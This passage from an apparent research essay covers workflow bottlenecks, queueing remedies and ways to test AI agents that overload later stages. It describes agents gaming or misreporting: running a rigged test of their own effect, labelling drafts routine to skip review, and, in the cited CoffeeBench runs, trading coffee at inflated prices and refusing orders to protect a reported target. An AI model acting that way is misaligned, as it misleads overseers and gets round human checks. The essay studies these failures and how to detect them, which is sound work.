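If output had fallen, at least some of the extra speed would have been useful. If output had risen, the extra speed would have been harmful, perhaps because reviewers were losing time sorting the backlog.

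Slowing a stage can lower a workflow's output even when speeding it up would not raise it. If writing and review can each handle 10 documents a day, slower writing reduces output, but with faster writing, review still limits output to 10. An agent that slows a stage and sees output drop would be wrong to treat the drop as a reason to ask for more speed there.

#### Backlogs and delays

A backlog can make almost any cut look harmless at first. If 140 drafts are waiting and the agent cuts back to 5 drafts a day, output would stay at 10 a day for 28 days while the backlog shrank by 5 a day, and then fall to 5. In a one-week test, output would be the same at 5 drafts a day as at 12.

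The review queue keeps growing when the agent writes 12 drafts a day, so that speed is enough to keep the reviewers supplied. At 5 a day the queue shrinks, which means that part of the output is coming from old drafts. The agent can divide the backlog by the daily shrinkage to find how many days the old drafts will last, then either run the test for longer than that or clear the backlog first.

Effects on quality take longer to appear. If the agent writes better drafts at 12 a day, the reviewers won't reach the first of them for 14 working days, so a five-day test would miss the improvement. Coz handles delays by leaving a 10-millisecond gap after each experiment, and by doubling the length of later experiments if the program reaches too few progress points. A laboratory agent whose samples take days to react and dry would need a gap at least that long, and a software agent might have to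 wait for the next monthly release.

Random variation limits what a short test can detect. Suppose the number of finished documents varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2. The difference in average daily output between a ten-day baseline and a five-day test then has a standard error of about 1.1 documents. The test would clearly show a fall from 10 documents a day to 5, but a fall to 9 could easily be chance.

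#### Other changes at the same time

If a reviewer comes back from leave in the week the agent slows down, output may rise because of the reviewer's return rather than the agent's change of speed. Switching between the two speeds several times, in random order, makes such coincidences less likely to mislead. Curtsinger and Berger choose their experiments at random for a similar reason, because a fixed order can exaggerate or hide an effect that changes over time.

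Several agents can also confuse one another. Suppose two agents each write 8 drafts a day for reviewers who can handle 10, with no backlog. Either agent could slow to 2 drafts a day without reducing the team's output, and could conclude that its other 6 were unnecessary. If both slowed to 2, the team would finish only 4 documents a day. The agents need to take turns slowing down and share what they find before either makes a lasting change.

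#### Permission and motive

The test requires a count of finished work and permission to slow down, and an agent may have neither. Other people may have planned their week around 24 drafts a day. If reviewers and releasers could keep up with that pace, five days at half speed would also mean 60 fewer finished documents. A person should probably approve the test first, and the agent can at least ask for the count.

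An agent scored on drafts also has a reason to avoid testing whether it is causing a bottleneck. Slowing to 12 drafts a day for five days lowers its total by 60, whatever the result. It might skip the test, or run one that is bound to favour it. For example, it could wait until the queue was empty, cut its speed to 5 drafts a day, and report that finished documents had fallen by half. The report would be true, but it would not show whether any speed above 10 was useful.

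An agent can recognize a problem and still not act on it, as So's experiment with the profit objective showed. A team that relies on an agent to test itself should therefore choose the speeds and dates in advance and do its own count of the finished documents, or have outside evaluators run a randomized comparison.

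## Ways to align one stage with the whole pipeline

Once a team knows that review is the bottleneck, the simplest remedy is to stop the agent from starting drafts that the reviewers have no time for. *Standing on the shoulders of Giants* (Goldratt, 2006) traces this idea to Henry Ford, whose flow lines had so little space between workstations that workers had to stop when it filled up.

### Limits on work in progress

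Goldratt's version is drum-buffer-rope. The drum is the constraint's schedule, which sets the pace for the whole plant. The buffer is work that reaches the constraint a little early, so a delay upstream doesn't leave the constraint idle. The rope is a signal that releases new material only as fast as the constraint uses it. For the document team, the drum is the schedule of 10 reviews a day, the buffer is a few drafts in the queue, and the rope is a rule that the agent gets a new topic whenever a reviewer finishes a draft.

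Conventional schedules add spare time at every step. *A comparison of drum-buffer-rope (DBR) and critical chain (CC) buffering techniques* (Gray, Felan and colleagues, 2000) explains that drum-buffer-rope uses spare time to protect only a few critical places, such as the constraint and the shipping area.

Goldratt measures the buffer in time. A plant releases the material for an order at a set interval before the order is due. Half the current lead time is a good first choice. If documents now take 14 working days, the team would hand the agent each topic seven working days before the document is due. Staff give priority to orders that have used up more than two-thirds of their interval. The plant shortens the interval if fewer than 5 percent of orders get that far and lengthens it if more than 10 percent do. This works for the document team only if nobody promises readers more than 10 documents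 a day.

Constant work in progress, or CONWIP, which Spearman and colleagues introduced in 1990, is simpler still. A production line has a fixed number of cards, each job carries one, and a new job can start only when a finished job gives up its card. Hopp and Spearman (2004), in *To Pull or Not to Pull*, argue that Toyota's production methods work because they cap work in progress, and that this cap is easier to set correctly than a limit on the rate of new work. A manager can count the work in progress but can only estimate capacity. Suppose the manager sets the agent to 10 drafts a day and the reviewers can handle only 9.5. The queue grows by half a draft a day, or 125 drafts in a working year. With a cap, the agent has to wait for reviewers to finish drafts before it starts more, so the manager doesn't need to know the reviewers' capacity.

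The table applies the single-reviewer model to an agent that averages 24 drafts a day and a reviewer who averages 10, with both taking a random amount of time per draft. The limit covers every draft in writing or review.

| Limit on drafts | Reviewed per day | Average days from start of writing to end of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0.50 |
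| 20 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A limit of 5 reduces the team's output by less than 1 percent. Raising it to 20 recovers the lost output but makes every draft take four times as long.

Toyota's kanban system sets a separate limit on the work in progress between each pair of stations. Hopp and Spearman report that a single cap on the whole line gives more output for the same amount of work in progress, because stations never have to stop for lack of space. Goldratt likewise warns that when the limits between stations are tight, a breakdown at one station soon stops its neighbours.

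The evidence for these limits comes mostly from factories. Moog, a valve maker that Hopp or Spearman advised, cut assembly lead time from 23 days to 6 with a CONWIP system and a more streamlined flow. Because the two changes were combined, the effect of the cap alone is unclear. Watson et al. (2007) cite academic tests in which plants using Goldratt's methods outperformed plants using several rival systems. In *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, Trietsch (2004) calls Goldratt's approach "neither a theory nor a correct methodology" but agrees that it often brings major successes.

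Limits fail when people override them, and Hopp and Spearman say that overriding happens almost everywhere in some circumstances. People will be strongly tempted to override a limit that leaves an agent idle, because an idle agent looks like waste. The agent might also get around a limit on the number of drafts by writing longer ones. If each draft took twice as long to review, the reviewers would finish only 5 a day while the queue stayed within its limit. Setting the limit in hours of review work would prevent that.

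### Back-pressure

Back-pressure routing tells a person who works at two stages which job to do next, which a cap on the whole line doesn't do. *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput* (Tassiulas and Ephremides, 1992) introduced it for radio networks in which some links can't operate at the same time. Each link's weight is the backlog at the sending end minus the backlog at the receiving end (*Novel Architectures and Algorithms for Delay Reduction in Back-pressure Scheduling and Routing*, 2009), and the network activates the set of links with the largest total weight. A stage therefore stops when the queue after it is longer than the queue before it.

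Tassiulas and Ephremides proved that their policy keeps the network stable at every combination of arrival rates that any other policy could handle. *Softpressure* (2019), which adapts the policy to road traffic, notes that the policy uses only current queue lengths and has no other parameters to learn.

Take the reviewer who also handles releases, and who can do 10 reviews or 20 releases in a day. With D drafts waiting for review and R reviewed documents waiting for release, and with each difference multiplied by the speed of the work, the weights are:

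reviewing: 10 × (D − R)

releasing: 20 × R

The reviewer reviews drafts while the number waiting (D) is more than three times the number of reviewed documents not yet released (R), and otherwise releases documents. With 30 drafts waiting, the reviewer switches to releasing once 10 reviewed documents have built up. If writers send 6 drafts a day, the reviewer releases all 6.

If the agent sends 24 drafts a day, the reviewer completes 8.4 reviews but only 3.2 releases a day under this rule, when the same person could release 6.7. The draft queue keeps growing, so the rule lets the release queue grow to a third of the draft queue's size, and the reviewer spends most of the day reviewing. The proof of stability doesn't apply, because no policy could handle 24 drafts a day. *TCP-Aware Backpressure Routing and Scheduling* (2013) makes the same point about feasible traffic and notes that networks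 can combine back-pressure with control over what enters.

One way to control how much work enters the pipeline is to base the agent's speed on the length of the queue. In *Delay-Aware Cross-Layer Design for Network Utility Maximization in Multi-hop Networks* (2010), each source sends less as the queue grows. Under a simple rule of this type, the agent would write 300/P drafts a day, up to its maximum of 24, where P is the number of drafts waiting for review. If reviewers handle 10 drafts a day, the queue settles at 30. If they speed up to 15, the queue shrinks to 20 and the agent speeds up to match without anyone changing its settings. The drawback is that there is always a queue, since the agent would run at full speed if the queue were short.

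### A price for the reviewers' time

The rules so far treat every draft alike, but some drafts make better use of a review than others. A shadow price is the end-to-end value lost when someone uses up one more unit of a scarce resource. (The $2,735 that Jonah put on an hour of Rogo's bottleneck machine was a rough one.) If λ is the shadow price of one review, v is the value of a finished document, and p is the chance that a review passes the draft, the agent should send a draft only if

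v ≥ λ/p

because a draft needs 1/p reviews on average.

Suppose that 8 of the agent's 24 daily drafts are strong and pass 90 percent of their reviews, while the other 16 are weak and pass 45 percent. If reviewers pick 10 at random, 60 percent pass, so the team finishes 6. This assumes that strong drafts always make up a third of those reviewed. If rejected drafts return to the same queue until they pass, weak drafts return more often and take up a larger share of the reviews, so output is closer to 5.4.

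Now the agent sends its strong drafts first. The day's 8 strong drafts take 8.9 reviews, and all 8 get finished. The remaining 1.1 reviews go to weak drafts, which adds another 0.5 finished documents. Output is 8.5 documents a day, over 40 percent more than with random picks, although no one writes or reviews any faster.

One more review a day would go to a weak draft and finish 0.45 of a document, so the shadow price of a review is 0.45 documents. At that price, a strong draft uses review time worth half a document, and a weak draft uses review time worth a full document. The agent should therefore send strong drafts and use weak ones, which only break even, just to fill spare time.

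Setting the value of a review too low does more harm than setting it too high. At 0.6, the agent would send no weak drafts and the team would finish 8 a day instead of 8.5. At 0.2, the agent would send all 24 drafts and the queue would come back. The right value also changes with the pipeline. If the agent slowed down and wrote 12 strong drafts a day, the reviewers would finish 9 and an extra review would be worth 0.9. If the reviewers had time to spare, the right value would be zero.

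The formula depends on accurate estimates of p. An agent that estimates its own pass rates could call every draft strong, so the team should compare its forecasts with the reviewers' decisions. The value v matters just as much. A weak draft about a safety problem might be worth three ordinary documents. Reviewing it would then yield the value of 1.35 ordinary documents on average, so reviewers should read it before the strong drafts. If the team gives every document the same value, the agent may stop writing about difficult subjects.

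### Rewarding the agent's effect on the whole

The team could reward the agent for what the whole team finishes instead of penalizing it for each review. This removes the conflict between the agent's score and the team's, but the reward is hard to learn from because it also depends on what everyone else did.

Suppose 100 agents each contribute to daily output, and each one's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 document. Total output then has a standard deviation of 10 documents, so an agent testing a small improvement needs about 100 times as many days to detect it in the total as in its own contribution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) raises this problem for a simulation in which 168 agents each choose a night of the week to go to a bar. Wolpert and Tumer expected each agent to learn very little from a reward shared among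 that many.

Their alternative is now known as a difference reward:

agent's reward = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions, with this agent's replaced by a fixed default)

An agent can be rewarded with G, the result for the whole team, minus what G would have been if the agent had taken a default action. The default can be doing nothing, which makes the reward the team's result with the agent minus its result without the agent. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so any change in its behaviour that raises G by 1 raises its reward by exactly 1. Much of the variation that other agents cause appears in both terms and cancels. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* shows that every reward of this form is aligned with G, but also that agents generally can't have rewards that are aligned with G and depend only on their own actions.

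If the document team finishes 10 documents a day with the agent and would finish 8 without it, the agent's reward is 2. The reward stays at 2 if the agent slows from 24 drafts a day to 12, so writing more drafts doesn't raise it. If too many drafts slow the reviewers to 7 documents a day, the reward falls to −1. But unless G also counts lead time, the agent has no reason to avoid a backlog that doesn't reduce the number of documents finished.

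Difference rewards don't add up to the team's total output, so they are a poor guide to how many agents to keep. If two agents each write 8 drafts a day for reviewers who can handle 10, removing either agent reduces output by 2 documents a day, but removing both reduces it by 10.

#### Estimating the result without the agent

The second term is hard to estimate because nobody observes the same day without the agent. Someone also has to decide what "without the agent" means. If the former writers would go back to writing, the team would finish 8 documents, and the agent's reward is 2. If nobody replaced the agent, the team would finish none, and the reward is 10. The same action scores best under either definition.

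If the team knows the formula for G, it can calculate the term directly. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) does this when the reward formula is known. When it isn't, the paper trains a neural network to estimate the reward, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the network.

For teams of language-model agents that communicate entirely in text, a better option is to replace one agent's message with an alternative and have the later agents finish the job again. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rank alternative messages. In a team of two agents, rankings based on four re-runs per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 re-runs, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the results.

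Chen and colleagues also prove that deleting an agent gives a biased estimate of its message's value, because later agents receive an input they wouldn't normally see. More re-runs don't remove that bias.

Re-runs are exact only if the text record contains everything that affects what happens next. A human reviewer remembers the first draft and gets tired, and a laboratory can't unmix a sample, so re-runs aren't guaranteed to be exact in either case. The method can also require a lot of computation. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation needed for this type of estimate grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

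Delayed effects can also hide the harm an agent does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the result without an agent from the actual result doesn't bias the agent's learning, provided the result without it is independent of its actions in the current run. That condition is easy to violate in a pipeline, where an agent's earlier work can affect later results. Suppose last week's flood of drafts has slowed the reviewers to 7 a day. If the team calculates today's reward by removing only today's drafts, it gets 7 both with and without them, so the agent isn't penalized for the slowdown.

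### More capacity at the bottleneck

The first three remedies make better use of the reviewers' time. But once reviewers spend all their time on strong drafts, the team can increase its output only by adding review capacity or automating some of the work.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that improves video recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Its agents propose changes, write the code and run live experiments on users. In three weeks, 374 ideas led to 100 experiments and 10 results good enough to launch. Each AgentX worker ran eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer working by hand, but increased the time people spent in the app by only 3.7 times as much per week, so the overall gain was large but smaller than the gain in experimentation. These are the developers' own figures.

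Of the 268 ideas that failed the first check, 64.7 percent needed a setting that another experiment or a reserved test group was already using. The AgentX team concludes that the best next step is to add a tool that looks up which settings are free before the agent proposes anything, rather than to make the agent smarter. This would cut wasted ideas but wouldn't free any settings, so output would rise only if enough good ideas remained for the settings already free.

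A separate AgentX study tested new designs for the recommendation model. Offline tests and other checks cut 214 candidates to 22 before any reached live users, which saved scarce testing capacity. Only 2 of the 22 qualified for launch, and the team calls online review the study's main bottleneck.

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an agent that improves ad-ranking models. The agent completed several times as many rounds of work per engineer-week as engineers did by hand. Engineers gained less when they used scripts to automate individual phases. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the agent's advantage to moving from phase to phase without waiting for an engineer to pass the work on. This fits the queueing theory, since work waits at handoffs.

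The paper reports the gain only in relative terms, and it counts a round as complete when it ends in a written proposal or a documented failure. If proposals need further testing before launch, that metric covers only one stage of the pipeline. But reviewers accepted the agent's proposals at a much higher rate than the baseline, so the agent doesn't seem to have shifted bad work onto them.

#### Cheaper measurements

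*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* proposes automating part of a laboratory's testing. Its agent would take a cheap measurement of each sample, use it to predict the result of an expensive one, and use the expensive instrument only when the prediction was uncertain. If that instrument could handle 10 samples a day and the agent sent it 40 percent of all samples, the laboratory could evaluate 25 samples a day.

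A quick hardness test, for example, can stand in for a test of a metal's tensile strength, but it can't detect hidden pores that make the metal break early. The agent might confidently judge such a sample to be normal, and no one would run the expensive tensile test that would have caught the problem. The proposal has no results yet. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) lists what a laboratory should settle first, including how many real measurements a prediction model needs in a new setting and when to stop using the model.

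A safer approach is to take fewer measurements during the search but still measure the final choice. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent with a limited budget chose which of a plate's small samples to measure. It typically measured the best one on about its seventh measurement, and it never reported a sample as the best without measuring it. The test covered one model and one plate, and a simulator supplied results the researchers had already collected.

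Running fewer experiments doesn't always save as much money as it seems to. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compares a chemistry campaign directed by an agent with one directed by people. The agent used 46 percent as many experiments, but its model calls cost $109.55, more than the chemistry, so the whole campaign was only 13 percent cheaper. If the laboratory's equipment is the bottleneck, using the agent may still be very worthwhile, because it freed more than half of the experimental slots for other work.

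### Checks that are slow on purpose

Automating a bottleneck is most contentious when the bottleneck is a human check. Supporters can point to the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI took over much of the reviewing without a rise in reverts. Critics can point to the A-Lab, whose software approved results that outside chemists later disputed.

An automated checker catches fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain a serious error. A checker that randomly misses a tenth of these flawed drafts lets through 1 percent of all drafts with an error. If the checker is the same model as the agent and misreads the same sources, it could let through nearly all of the flawed drafts. Measuring the speed of review would not reveal the difference.

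Speeding up some checks would also defeat their purpose. A live experiment has to run long enough for users to react. A second signature makes a named person responsible. At Meta, an engineer can stop the agent at the end of every stage. Gao and colleagues say this limits the damage from any one bad decision, for instance by catching invented code before an expensive training run. Yang and colleagues want software to check laboratory experiments for safety before they run, but note that verification still relies heavily on human experts, partly because some actions are irreversible.

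To tell a deliberate hold from a bottleneck, it helps to ask whether the team would keep the wait even with unlimited reviewers. If lawyers get two days to object to each document before release, more reviewers wouldn't shorten the wait, and the team wouldn't want them to. The hold doesn't reduce output either. A team that finishes 10 documents a day still releases 10 a day, each two days later, and by Little's law has 20 on hold at any time. An agent that looked only for queues could mistake those 20 documents for a bottleneck.

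Human review does limit output, but applying the earlier remedies to it can backfire. Unlike an agent rewarded for drafts, one rewarded for finished documents gains directly by avoiding review, perhaps by labelling its drafts as routine. Suppose 10 unreviewed documents a day went out alongside the 10 reviewed ones, and 1 in 100 of the unreviewed documents contained an error that cancelled the value of 200 documents. On average, the team would gain 10 documents a day and lose the value of 20, but the agent's score would count only the gain.

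The team should make safeguards fixed limits that the agent can't change or trade for more output. The people responsible for a safeguard should decide whether to keep it, and the agent can help by reporting how long the check takes and how often it finds a problem. Some human checks continue only out of habit, and nobody will find out which ones if the agent can't flag the delays they cause.

Teams can often automate part of a check and leave the rest to people. At AgentX's first gate, which combined human review with production checks, 91.4 percent of rejections were for problems with the testing platform, such as a setting already in use, or for missing data. Software could look up many of these problems. Only 1.2 percent of rejections, or about three ideas, were for weak reasoning or risk to the product, where human judgement matters most. The true number may be higher, because the team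 recorded one reason per idea and put platform conflicts first, so a risky idea that needed an occupied setting counted only as a conflict. If software resolves those conflicts, reviewers will have to catch the risky ideas that the conflicts used to block.

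## How to test agents for this failure

A test for this failure has to separate three possible causes. The agent may have no information about the queue, it may see the queue but not understand that its own speed causes it, or it may understand this and continue because more drafts raise its score. The agent writes 24 drafts a day in all three cases, so a tester has to change its circumstances and see which changes make it slow down.

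### Eight versions of one simulation

A discrete-event simulation of the document team is a cheap place to start. The agent can write up to 24 drafts a day, the reviewers can handle 10 and the team can release 20. Each simulated morning, the agent decides how many drafts to write and may send its manager a message. A run lasts 60 working days. The tester varies three things:

- whether the agent sees the review and release queues;
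- whether its score counts drafts written or documents finished;
- whether overload only delays work or also lowers output.

Testing two options for each of the three factors gives 8 conditions. To model how overload lowers output, the simulator can reduce a stage's capacity by 1 percent for every 4 drafts waiting there, up to 30 percent. This reduction represents the time staff lose sorting through the waiting drafts.

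Everything else should stay the same. Every agent's instructions should include the team's goal of getting useful documents to readers quickly. Otherwise, an agent that writes as fast as it can to raise its drafts score may just be following instructions. Agents also shouldn't see a running total of their score, because they could infer much of the hidden queue data from a daily count of finished documents. If an agent asks for queue data it isn't supposed to have, the simulator records the request and replies that the data isn't available.

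On day 31, review capacity rises from 10 to 30 and release capacity falls from 20 to 15, but nobody tells the agent. This moves the bottleneck from review to release and raises the best writing speed from 10 to 15. Su and colleagues describe real computing pipelines where the bottleneck also moves, shifting from data preparation to the machine-learning model and then to the processing of results as load increases.

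If every task takes exactly its average time, three simple ways of working give these totals:

| Drafts written per day | Finished, if overload only delays work | Finished, if overload also lowers output |
|---|---|---|
| 24 throughout | 750 | about 570 |
| 10 throughout | 600 | 600 |
| 10, then 15 from day 31 | 750 | 750 |

Where overload only delays work, an agent at full speed finishes as many documents as one that adapts perfectly, but it also leaves 690 drafts unfinished. The tester therefore has to measure lead time as well as output. An agent that slows to 10 and never checks again finishes 150 fewer documents, so the hidden change also helps the tester detect excessive caution.

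Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold for reward hacking at doing worse than ordinary behaviour, and whether the agent meets it depends on the period measured. The original writers, at 8 drafts a day, would finish 240 documents in the first 30 days and 480 over all 60. Where overload lowers output, the agent at full speed finishes about 220 in the first 30 days, fewer than the writers, but 570 over all 60, which is more. The tester should therefore analyse the two halves separately.

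A tougher comparison is a simple rule of starting a new draft only when fewer than 10 are unfinished. In a queueing model with one person at each stage and random task times, a team following this rule finishes 10.0 documents a day before the change and 14.9 after it, without anyone locating the bottleneck. If an agent does worse, its reasoning is adding little. The rule requires queue data, so a fixed writing speed is a fairer comparison when the agent can't see the queues.

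#### How many runs?

Each condition needs many runs. Long and colleagues played the same 25-week Beer Game 30 times with each of three models, keeping customer demand and prompts identical. For each model, the standard deviation of total cost was between 26 and 52 percent of the mean. Even the steadiest model's worst run cost 80 percent more than its average, so test results should include the worst run as well as the average. Taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order didn't reduce the variation between runs.

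A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per condition is 16 × (spread / gap)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The gap between 750 and 570 documents is about 25 percent, so detecting it would take about 17 runs per condition if results vary by 26 percent, and about 70 if they vary by 52 percent. With three runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, even at the smaller spread. The number of finished documents should vary less than Beer Game costs because the bottleneck caps it, so 30 runs per condition seems a reasonable start.

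#### What to record

For each run, the tester records the number of finished documents, the lead time (including the age of unfinished drafts), the day the agent first mentions the queue in its notes or messages, whether it tells the manager, and whether it slows down. The tester records the last three separately because an agent can do one without the others, as So's models did when they acknowledged a risk but didn't recommend telling the board.

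To also test the agent's understanding, the tester copies the whole simulation on day 20, including the agent's memory, and asks the copy what would happen to output and waiting times if the agent wrote half as many drafts. The original agent never sees the question, so it can't pick up a hint from it.

### What the results would mean

The clearest evidence comes from the conditions where overload lowers output:

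| Likely cause | Can't see the queues | Sees them, scored on drafts | Sees them, scored on finished work | Copy's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of information | Full speed | Slows down | Slows down | Right once it sees the queues |
| Lack of understanding | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed | Wrong |
| Willingness to harm the whole for its score | Full speed | Full speed | Slows down | Right |

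An agent that sees the queues and is scored on finished work has the information and the incentive to slow down. If it still writes 24 drafts a day, it probably doesn't understand the pipeline. If it slows down under these conditions but not when it is scored on the number of drafts, the score is driving its behaviour.

The conditions where overload only delays work need more care, because slowing down there doesn't raise the number of finished documents. Even an agent that understands queues well may see no reason to slow down, since the only reason is the sentence about getting documents to readers quickly. An agent that slows down when overload reduces output, but not when it only lengthens waiting times, is probably ignoring that sentence.

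Real results will be messier than the table. The same agent might understand the pipeline in half its runs and misread it in the rest, so its average would resemble none of the rows. An agent that withholds effort for some other reason could also look considerate, so the tester needs its predictions and messages as well as its writing speed.

### Existing tests

Existing tests cover parts of this design, but none of those below varies all three factors separately.

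#### Supply chains

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this failure most directly. The researchers had language models play the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation, with each agent trying to minimise its own stage's costs. They ran each setup 32 times for 20 rounds. When they replaced one weaker model with a stronger one at any stage upstream of the retailer, that stage's cost fell, but the whole chain's cost rose above its level with four weaker models. Replacing all four lowered the total cost, from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek's models.

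When the agents could see stock and backlogs at every stage, upgrading one of them no longer raised the total. The added information may explain this, but the prompt that announced the shared data also told the agents to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", so the researchers changed the agents' information and their goal at the same time. The eight-condition design avoids this problem by changing one at a time.

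Jiang and colleagues also found that the agents gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sharing data with the agents lowered costs but didn't correct this mistake.

An older experiment with people can be adapted to test how sharing information affects agents. Croson and Donohue varied whether players shared stock data. Sharing reduced the swings in orders but didn't eliminate them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) sets up the same comparison for language models, with 11 teams in each condition playing for 48 weeks.

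#### Simulated businesses

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language-model agent trying to maximise its own income. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, earning $15,925, compared with $3,163 for a rule-based roaster. Three of the eight models did worse than the rule-based roaster.

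Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram for green coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7, and Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farms. This counts as a better result because the benchmark scores only the roaster. Adding up all six firms' incomes would better show whether the chain gained anything.

The researchers then required each roaster to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose its role. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such deals every time.

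In another version, the target was net income, and the accounting rules let the roasters book a profit by swapping overpriced beans. To protect its reported income, one roaster then turned away orders from both retailers, the next stage in the workflow, because filling them would have used up the overpriced beans first.

This is good evidence that the agents were willing to harm the whole, but their instructions had pushed them that way. The prompt for the revenue target told them that every other metric was irrelevant to their evaluation. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades. Each pairing also had only three runs, perhaps because a 90-day run with six agents cost an average of $124. If one agent costs a sixth as much, 240 runs of the document simulation would cost about $5,000.

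Other business simulations score the agent on the whole operation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes tests in which an agent runs a vending machine, a supermarket or an online shop, and researchers judge it by its final balance. In *AutoVend* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues gave one agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. The agent chose products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for every visit to refill a machine.

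Four of the five models ended with less money than a rule-based system, which finished with 211,000 yuan. Those four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000. The agent controlled every stage and its score covered all of them, so a narrow score can't explain the poor results. Customer demand was hidden from the agent, but it was hidden from the rule-based system too.

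Individual metrics were a poor guide to how much money a model made. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and had the smallest pricing errors, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of site-days and it finished with only 103,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the largest pricing errors but made the most money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its gross profit between the early and late parts of the run, but spent most of the increase on storage and visits. In one case it paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. These comparisons come from three runs per model in one simulated world.

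#### Factories

Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, test agents in Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. In each of 24 tasks, an agent writes code to place and connect machines. After every step, the simulator runs the factory for 60 seconds of game time and counts how many of the target items come out. For most solid items the goal is 16. (Hopkins and colleagues' later conference version has 33 tasks.)

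Counting finished items over a set period is a good measure of a factory's throughput, and one misplaced machine can jam the whole factory. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 7 of the 24 tasks. On the harder ones, agents often made quick progress, then stalled or went backwards because they broke existing parts of the factory while adding new ones. Those scores are far out of date, but the measure is still useful. To test for this failure, a tester could give an agent one section of a working factory, score it on that section's output, and also count the whole factory's finished items.

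#### Spotting a bad agent by its actions

Pan and colleagues used their traffic and pandemic simulations, including the case where cars stop on the on-ramp, to build Polynomaly, a test of whether software can spot a harmful policy without access to the true reward. The software gets a trusted policy, usually a smaller network with acceptable results, and has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and excluded unclear cases, leaving 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

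The detectors let the unknown policy run and compare its choices with those the trusted policy would make in the same situations. One detector takes the average difference over the run, and another takes the gap between the largest and smallest differences. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

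| Policies trained on | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals weighted wrongly | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 55% | 71% |
| Narrowing road, goals weighted wrongly | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic rules, political cost left out | 60% | 88% |

A third detector, which averaged a different measure of distance, did the same or worse on every task. No detector was reliable on all five tasks. On the scope misspecification, where the proxy covered only the road near the merge, the best detectors got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. That task had only 16 policies, so this figure is rough.

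These detectors flag unusual behaviour, which isn't the same as harmful behaviour. If the trusted agent always wrote 10 drafts a day, an agent that correctly sped up to 15 after the bottleneck moved would look suspicious. The method also requires the probability of each possible action, which users of commercial language models often can't get.

### Field tests

A simulation tests an agent against assumptions about how reviewers behave. To find out how real reviewers respond, a team has to experiment on its own pipeline, and the usual kind of experiment gives the wrong answer.

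In an A/B test, the experimenter gives a new tool to a random subset of people and compares them with the rest. Suppose the document team has two groups of writers that each produce 4 drafts a day, and the agent triples one group's output to 12. Both groups still send their drafts to the same reviewers, who handle 10 a day in order of arrival. Three-quarters of the drafts now come from the group with the agent, so it gets three-quarters of the reviews.

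| Finished per day | Group with the agent | Group without it | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| During the test, reviewers handle 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| During the test, overload cuts reviewers to 7 | 5.25 | 1.75 | 7 |

In both versions of the test, the group with the agent finishes three times as much as the group without it. But the team's total output rises only 25 percent in one version and falls in the other. Comparing the two groups makes the agent look better than it is, because the agent also lowers the other group's output, from 4 documents a day to 2.5 in the version where the total rises. Statisticians call this interference, which means that treating one group changes the results of the other.

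Lead time is misleading in the opposite direction. If 16 drafts arrive and 10 leave each day, 120 are waiting after 20 days, and a new draft from either group waits 12 days. The A/B test would find no difference in waiting time, even though the agent has caused a long wait for everyone.

Interference could also affect studies that, like the one by He and colleagues, compare workers who use AI with coworkers who don't. This could happen if the two groups share reviewers and the study counts work that has passed review.

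#### Randomizing whole teams

One solution is to randomly assign the agent to whole teams, including the people who write, review and release the work. If the agent overloads a team's reviewers, that team's results get worse, and the harm shows up in the comparison with teams that don't have the agent.

The drawback is that each team counts as one observation, however many documents it produces. If output varies by 25 percent from team to team and the agent changes it by 25 percent, the earlier rule of thumb requires about 16 teams with the agent and 16 without. Few organisations have that many similar teams, though comparing each team with its own past output can reduce the number needed. The teams also must not share a later stage. Two research groups that send samples to the same instrument, for example, would interfere with each other as the two groups of writers did.

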